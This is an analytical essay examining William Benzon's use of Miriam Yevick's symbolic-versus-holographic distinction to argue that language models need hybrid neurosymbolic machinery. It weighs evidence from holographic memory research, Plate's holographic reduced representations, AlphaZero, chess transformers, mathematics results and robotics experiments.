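The link to real holograms came in June 2026. Brady and Nero (2026), in *Dense Holographic Associative Memories*, proved that two volume holograms, which fill a thickness of material instead of a thin film, can compute the same formula:

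1. Light carrying the query x passes through the first hologram. Each stored key has its own code, a pattern of light along a line, and the code comes out with strength kᵢ·x.
2. A detector reads the line. Electronics recover the strengths, apply the softmax, and send the codes out again with strengths aᵢ.
3. The second hologram turns each code into the value vᵢ, and the values add up to the output.

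The electronic step is essential. A single hologram between input and output weights each stored pattern in simple proportion to its overlap with the cue. Take three stored patterns with overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the cue | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share with one hologram | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Share with softmax, λ = 20 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
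| Share with softmax, λ = 50 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

A single hologram returns a blur of A and B, while the softmax picks out A. Yevick's logic has only linear filtering, so it lacks the step that turns a hologram into attention.

The proof also does not cover most of a language model. In attention, the stored patterns are keys and values that the model computes from the prompt and from its own answer so far. In holographic terms, the prompt is therefore on the plate as well as in the beam, and the training texts are not on the plate. Benzon's claim is about the trained weights, and in models like GPT-3 about two thirds of these are in other layers, called feed-forward layers. Mor Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that feed-forward layers also work as memories, with keys that respond to patterns in text. That is closer to what Benzon needs, but it makes the weights an associative memory, which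 need not be a hologram. Holograms can compute attention, but this does not make a language model holographic.

Brady and Nero have demonstrated the functions of one recording cell, built from diodes, but the full memory is still a design. They calculate that a 10 mm thick hologram could hold about 1,600 codes at one location, and they do not claim the theory's exponential capacity. They expect demand to come from machine vision, because language arrives as a nearly serial stream and so makes little use of optics' ability to process a whole image at once. This focus on vision is closer to Yevick's original examples than to Benzon's extension.

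Brady and Nero also revisit an old objection to holograms in the brain. When the physicist Pieter van Heerden proposed that memory works like a volume hologram, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins replied that each synapse would have to act on the whole input, whereas real neurons have sparse and local connections. Brady and Nero's device avoids this problem by using small shifts of the material to distinguish recordings, which keeps the connections local. They don't claim to model the brain, so the objection still applies to theories that do.

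### Can a hologram hold a sentence?

A reader of Benzon's post on LessWrong objected that none of this would have been new to Hinton. Hinton's doctoral student Tony Plate had published a paper on holographic representations in 1991. Benzon replied that "everyone" has known about holography "since 'forever'", and that his point was Yevick's match between two kinds of object and two kinds of computing. This addresses who knew about holography, but Plate's method poses a problem for the match itself.

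In the 1991 paper, Plate, in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, wanted to store structures such as "Jane saw Spot" in a vector of fixed length. Simply adding the vectors for the three words won't do, because "Spot saw Jane" has the same sum. Plate therefore binds each filler (Jane, Spot) to its role (the one who sees, the one seen) by circular convolution. For a role r and a filler f, the result t has the elements

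tⱼ = Σₖ rₖ fⱼ₋ₖ

where the subscripts wrap round at the end. If r is (0, 1, 0) and f is (5, 2, 7), t is (7, 5, 2), which is f moved one place round the ring. Plate's role vectors consist of random numbers, so t is a sum of many shifted copies of f with different weights. Correlating t with r moves each copy back into place. The copies add up to something close to f, and everything else amounts to noise. In terms of frequencies, binding multiplies two spectra, much as a hologram records the product of two beams.

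The whole sentence is then a single sum:

see + (agent ⊛ Jane) + (object ⊛ Spot)

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution. To find out whom Jane saw, one correlates the sum with "object". This gives a noisy version of Spot, and a separate "clean-up" memory, which holds every known item, returns the nearest one. Because the sum is no longer than the vectors that went into it, it can itself be a filler. "Spot ran" can take Spot's place as the thing Jane saw. Plate tested two simple machines of this kind in simulation, with vectors of 1,024 elements.

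Symbols are well suited to representing a short sentence with a subject, a verb and an object. Plate also represents such a sentence with an operation from holography, and can still tell who did what to whom. So an object's symbolic structure doesn't show that it lies outside the holographic regime.

Benzon could still defend Yevick's law as a claim about efficiency. In the longer journal version, *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) calculates that three pairs of items from a stock of 1,024 carry just under 60 bits of information, while a vector that holds them comfortably has 512 numbers. That is a lot of storage for a very short message, as the law predicts. Plate's machine for reading out long sequences also has a stack and a control loop that chooses between three sets of actions at each step, so Benzon could fairly call it a mixture of both regimes.

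Transformers may do something similar to Plate's binding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers, but the comparison is close only when the keys hardly overlap and attention concentrates on a few tokens. The broad averaging that Ramsauer and colleagues found in early layers does not meet the second condition.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how language models work out which items in a list belong together. Given "Ann has the pie, Tom has the jam", for example, a model has to link Ann with the pie and Tom with the jam. Earlier studies had found that models retrieve the answer by the position of its group in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* examines how this method becomes unreliable as the list grows and proposes two more, one that uses the other word in the group and one that uses a pointer to the answer itself. None of the three is circular convolution,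 but a trained network can evidently keep track of relations between items without a separate symbolic component. Benzon therefore needs evidence about efficiency or reliability to show that such a component would help.

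## What Benzon concludes about language models and hybrid systems

Benzon thinks that larger language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. His reasons are spread over several texts, but they amount to this argument:

1. The world contains both geometrically simple and geometrically complex objects, and an intelligent system has to deal with both.
2. Symbolic computation suits the simple objects, and neural computation suits the complex ones.
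3. Language models belong to the neural regime.
4. Therefore scaling up language models will not suffice, and they need symbolic machinery as well.

In the introduction to *What Miriam Yevick Saw*, Benzon writes that if Yevick is right, the current debate about scaling is ill-posed. He thinks her work supports critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who say that AI also needs symbolic mechanisms.

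The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because step 2 only concerns which regime needs fewer resources, and a system with enough resources can use the other one. In 2026 Benzon supplies the missing premise, that intelligence has to work with finite resources. The conclusion then depends on how much more computation the wrong regime needs. If a neural network needs twice as much for a symbolic problem, a bigger network will do, but if it needs a trillion times as much, scaling won't work. Neither Yevick nor Benzon gives a figure.

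### Intelligence as assigning work

In 2025, Benzon drew on the same argument to propose a definition of intelligence as the capacity to assign computing power to symbolic processes, neural processes or both, as the problem requires. He contrasts this with the usual definition, the ability to learn and use a range of strategies to solve problems and achieve goals. He grants that the usual definition is probably correct in some sense, but says it gives researchers little guidance because it specifies no mechanism. In an April 2026 coda to *Three Principles of Intelligence (That Aren't Principles of Computation)*, he shortens his own definition to "regime matching".

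The inference about superintelligence comes from a summary that Claude wrote and Benzon adopted as the 2025 paper's abstract. According to the summary, a language model's breadth of knowledge doesn't make it superintelligent, and a superintelligent system would have to be better than people at switching between the two regimes, which would require new architectures as well as scale.

Because the definition of intelligence names a mechanism, it would exclude a purely neural system that solved every problem people can solve, so it assumes what the argument is supposed to establish. It also doesn't specify what assigns work to each regime. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Brandon Colelough asks for something similar, a "conductor" that decides when each kind of processing should take over. He would call a conductor that worked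 in every domain artificial general intelligence. But a language model that runs a program instead of working out a sum directly is already assigning work between regimes, and it learned to do so in training, which is some evidence against the need for a new architecture.

### AlphaZero and chain of thought

Benzon's model of a hybrid is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Before each move it builds a tree of possible continuations. At every position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

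Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, and P is the neural network's first guess at how promising the move is. N counts visits to the position, n counts the times the search has tried this move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term steers the search towards promising moves that it has seldom tried. At a new position the network estimates who will win, and the program uses that estimate to update Q for every move that led there. The tree and the rules of the game are symbolic, and the judgement of positions is neural.

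*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much search improves AlphaZero's play. The network had a rating of 1992 when it chose the move leading to the position it valued most, and 2470 when it also searched for 400 steps per move. With a gap that size, the stronger player would be expected to score about 94% of the points in a match.

Benzon sees chain of thought as the inverse of AlphaZero's architecture. In AlphaZero, a symbolic procedure controls the computation and calls a neural network, whereas in chain of thought the network controls the computation and writes out symbols. Claude's summary therefore describes chain of thought as a neural system navigating symbolic space. For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408.

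The inversion isn't exact, because AlphaZero's program generates only legal moves, while nothing outside a language model's network stops it from making an error such as 17 × 4 = 78. Chain of thought produces strings in steps, as symbolic computation does, but any rules it follows are in the network's weights.

### Chess and language

In *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence*, Benzon argues that chess misled AI researchers. They chose it early because people regarded it as the height of human reasoning and because its small board, few kinds of piece and fixed rules suited computers. Language, by contrast, has open-ended rules and diffuse purposes, and people use it to talk about everything they encounter as creatures with bodies.

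Benzon had meant to argue that AI was still mesmerised by chess, but he dropped the argument because language is so obviously different from chess that he couldn't see how anyone would confuse the two. He now thinks the field was mesmerised by computation itself and assumed that the first principles of intelligence were those of computing. A Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, whereas an animal has to act in a complex world before its energy runs out. Benzon therefore calls embodiment a formal condition of intelligence. The article Claude drafted for him gives the example of a deer, whose visual system must not use more calories than the deer can find.

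The same article says that a smartphone can beat any human at chess but can't run a language model at the level of GPT-4, because language needs massive data centres. This was already out of date. Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025 that is small enough for a recent phone, does better than the original GPT-4 on hard science questions.

The contrast also changes what "geometrically complex" means. For Yevick, the term described a single pattern, such as a Chinese character. Here it describes a whole domain and is combined with unboundedness, although a domain can have one property without the other. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but the rules for adding them are short. Yevick's standard examples of complexity include Chinese characters, which form a finite set. Showing that language is unbounded therefore doesn't show that it belongs on the neural side.

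### Where language and language models belong

Language is hard to place in the scheme, and the sources put it in different places:

| Source | Language | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Yevick, 1978 | the sequential mode, used for describing | |
| Benzon and Hays, 1988, as Benzon recalls it in 2025 | between the two modes | neural |
| Benzon, February 2026 | part of a geometrically complex reality | neural |
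| Claude, April 2026 | the sequential output of an associative system | symbolic, approximating a holographic system |

This is partly a difference of subject, since a sentence is a short string of symbols while the world it describes may be arbitrarily complex. But whether language is complex or lies between the modes affects Benzon's argument. If it is complex, a neural network is the right tool for it, and he has less reason to expect a language model to have trouble with language. If it lies between the modes, the figural principle applies and the model needs both modes.

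The last row reverses step 3 of the argument. In *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object*, Benzon describes a language model as a content-addressed memory that runs on an ordinary computer, and says the model can't calculate very effectively. Claude replies that such a model is, in Yevick's terms, a symbolic system approximating a holographic one, and expects it to be weak at spatial reasoning and at taking in a scene at a glance. Later in the same dialogue, Claude calls the model "the associative system" and describes it as using symbolic help with calculation.

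Claude's reversal confuses the model with the machine that runs it. By that reasoning, AlexNet would also be symbolic, because it ran on digital chips. More seriously, a theory that allows both classifications can explain a weakness in either calculation or perception after the fact, so it predicts neither. The rest of this section uses Benzon's usual classification, in which language models are neural and should have trouble with symbolic objects.

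### Neural systems on symbolic problems

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play chess at grandmaster level without search, even though a network ought to play chess badly without it. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained the transformer, which has 270 million parameters, on these 15 billion estimates. To play, it rated every legal move and chose the one with the highest rating. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

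The transformer learned to do in one pass much of what people had thought required a search, but the result has limits. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. The training also depended on search, because Stockfish had used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce the labels. In overwhelmingly won positions, the transformer sometimes failed to make progress, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the transformer's top moves.

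Some chess positions even favour recognition over search. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Chess engines that rely on search often misjudge these positions, because looking a fixed number of moves ahead can't show that the attack will never succeed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) includes a fortress in which a network without search finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

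Mathematics is a harder test for Benzon because proofs are highly symbolic. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a hybrid system that wrote proofs in formal languages for a computer to check. It solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, but took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, a gold-medal score, writing in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. This isn't a controlled comparison, since models had improved generally over the year, but formal languages and computer checking were evidently no longer necessary at that level.

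In March 2026 Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (note quoted in Willison 2026). In October, six months after Benzon remarked that language models calculate poorly, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

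### Results in favour of hybrids

Marcus has publicised a robotics experiment as evidence for the other side. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play Towers of Hanoi with blocks. The arm has to move a tower from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The hybrid system learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, planned with a standard symbolic planner, and used small neural networks to detect the blocks and move the arm. The researchers compared it with π0, a large neural model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They trained π0 on 300 demonstrations and also tested a version that received the correct plan step by step.

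| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, concludes that neural networks should recognise patterns while classical techniques help with planning. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, seven in a row will succeed about 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to π0's 34%. Poor execution alone could therefore account for the three-block result, and Duggan and colleagues attribute most failures to it rather than to a wrong order of moves. The last column, which Marcus doesn't mention, shows that π0 did worse when it had the correct plan, so the lack of a plan can't have been its main problem.

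The four-block result is more telling, because π0 had never seen four blocks and tended to start with the moves for three. But the version given the correct plan made the same mistake. In a separate test, GPT-5 was shown pictures of the start and the goal, and wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. GPT-5 could clearly plan, but the symbolic planner is more reliable and uses far less computation, which is a good reason to use one.

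*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) offers better support. A model that handles images and text searches a simulated home for the few facts relevant to a chore and writes them down as a formal planning problem, which a tree search then solves. The system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another. It did much better than free-form chain-of-thought reasoning at every model size in the study, so here explicit rules added something that writing out steps did not. A small model with the search was also more reliable than a much larger one without it.

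Adding symbolic parts to a neural system can also reduce the data it needs. The researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A hybrid system that uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them needs a tenth as many.

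Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system is also plainly a hybrid. One of its two parts, AlphaProof, solved three of the four problems by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes the proofs and a symbolic program checks them. But this isn't the division of labour Benzon's argument predicts. Formal proofs belong on the symbolic side, yet a neural network did much of the work of finding these, and the symbolic program was essential for verifying them.

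### What could count against the thesis?

In the April dialogue, Benzon responds to language models' successes by observing that chain of thought and agents give a model a memory outside itself, as paper does for a person doing long division. He calls the debate between neural and hybrid systems "still born", and takes this external memory as a sign that the symbolic regime is already coming back. Claude extends the point to document retrieval and tools, which it describes as patches that rediscover Yevick's result.

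William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal gave mathematical support for part of this in 2023 by showing how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups many times. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer that must answer in a single pass can't follow arbitrarily many swaps. It can follow them if it may write down where the ball is after each one. With enough written steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time.

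Yevick's paper lacks a result of this sort. But the result shows only that a network needs steps, which it can carry out without a separate program with explicit rules. If Benzon counts any written step as symbolic, then every current reasoning model is a hybrid and his thesis is true, but it is no longer an objection to scaling, because the models that companies are scaling up already write steps.

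Marcus's argument has the same difficulty. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic because leaked source code shows a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules. He takes this as vindication and says such parts, not scaling, make the agent better, but he doesn't compare it with a version that lacks them. Nearly all useful software contains if-then rules, so by this standard hardly any product built on a language model could count against his view.

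A testable version of Benzon's thesis would have to separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of explicit rules. One test would give one copy of a language model a scratchpad and a second copy both a scratchpad and a rule-based planner or solver, with the same amount of computation for each. On Benzon's account, the second copy should do better on problems with short descriptions, by a margin that grows as the problems get longer, and should gain little on faces or crowded scenes. Researchers would have to classify the problems as simple or complex before seeing the scores. If the copy with only a scratchpad did as well on long symbolic problems, that would count heavily against the thesis. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* comes fairly close to the first half of this test, and the result favours Benzon. The Olympiad results suggest that the advantage may disappear as models improve.

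### Marcus, Sutton and the claim about objects

The best-known argument against hybrids comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods that use more computing power keep overtaking those systems. In 2025 he told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most researchers seem to disagree. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone could match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no.

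Sutton and Benzon disagree less than they seem to. Sutton recommends two general methods, learning and search, and AlphaZero, the hybrid Benzon takes as his model, uses both with no human strategy built in. Sutton objects to people writing knowledge in by hand, and a symbolic component doesn't require that. Duggan and colleagues' hybrid learned its planning rules from demonstrations, though people had labelled the steps. Sutton's lesson would count against Benzon only if the symbolic part had to be written by hand, and nothing in Yevick's argument implies that it does.

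Marcus reaches nearly the same conclusion as Benzon, but he starts from what systems are good at, with the slogan "Different tools for different jobs". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on combining language models with solvers, Stefan Szeider (2026) similarly argues that language models are fluent and flexible but unreliable at exact reasoning, while solvers are exact but rigid and need a formal model of the problem. Such comparisons have to be redone whenever the systems change, and language models have changed a great deal. Benzon starts from the objects instead. If he is right, an engineer could tell which regime a problem needs before building anything, and better models would not change the answer.

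AlphaZero doesn't fit that claim well. Its symbolic and neural parts work on the same chess positions. The rules determine which moves are legal, and the network estimates who is winning, so the division depends on the question being asked rather than the object. Benzon could answer that the tree of possible games is one object and the position another. But a position has at most 32 pieces on 64 squares. Benzon himself offers this as the standard example of a simple, well-defined domain, yet AlphaZero uses the neural network to evaluate it.
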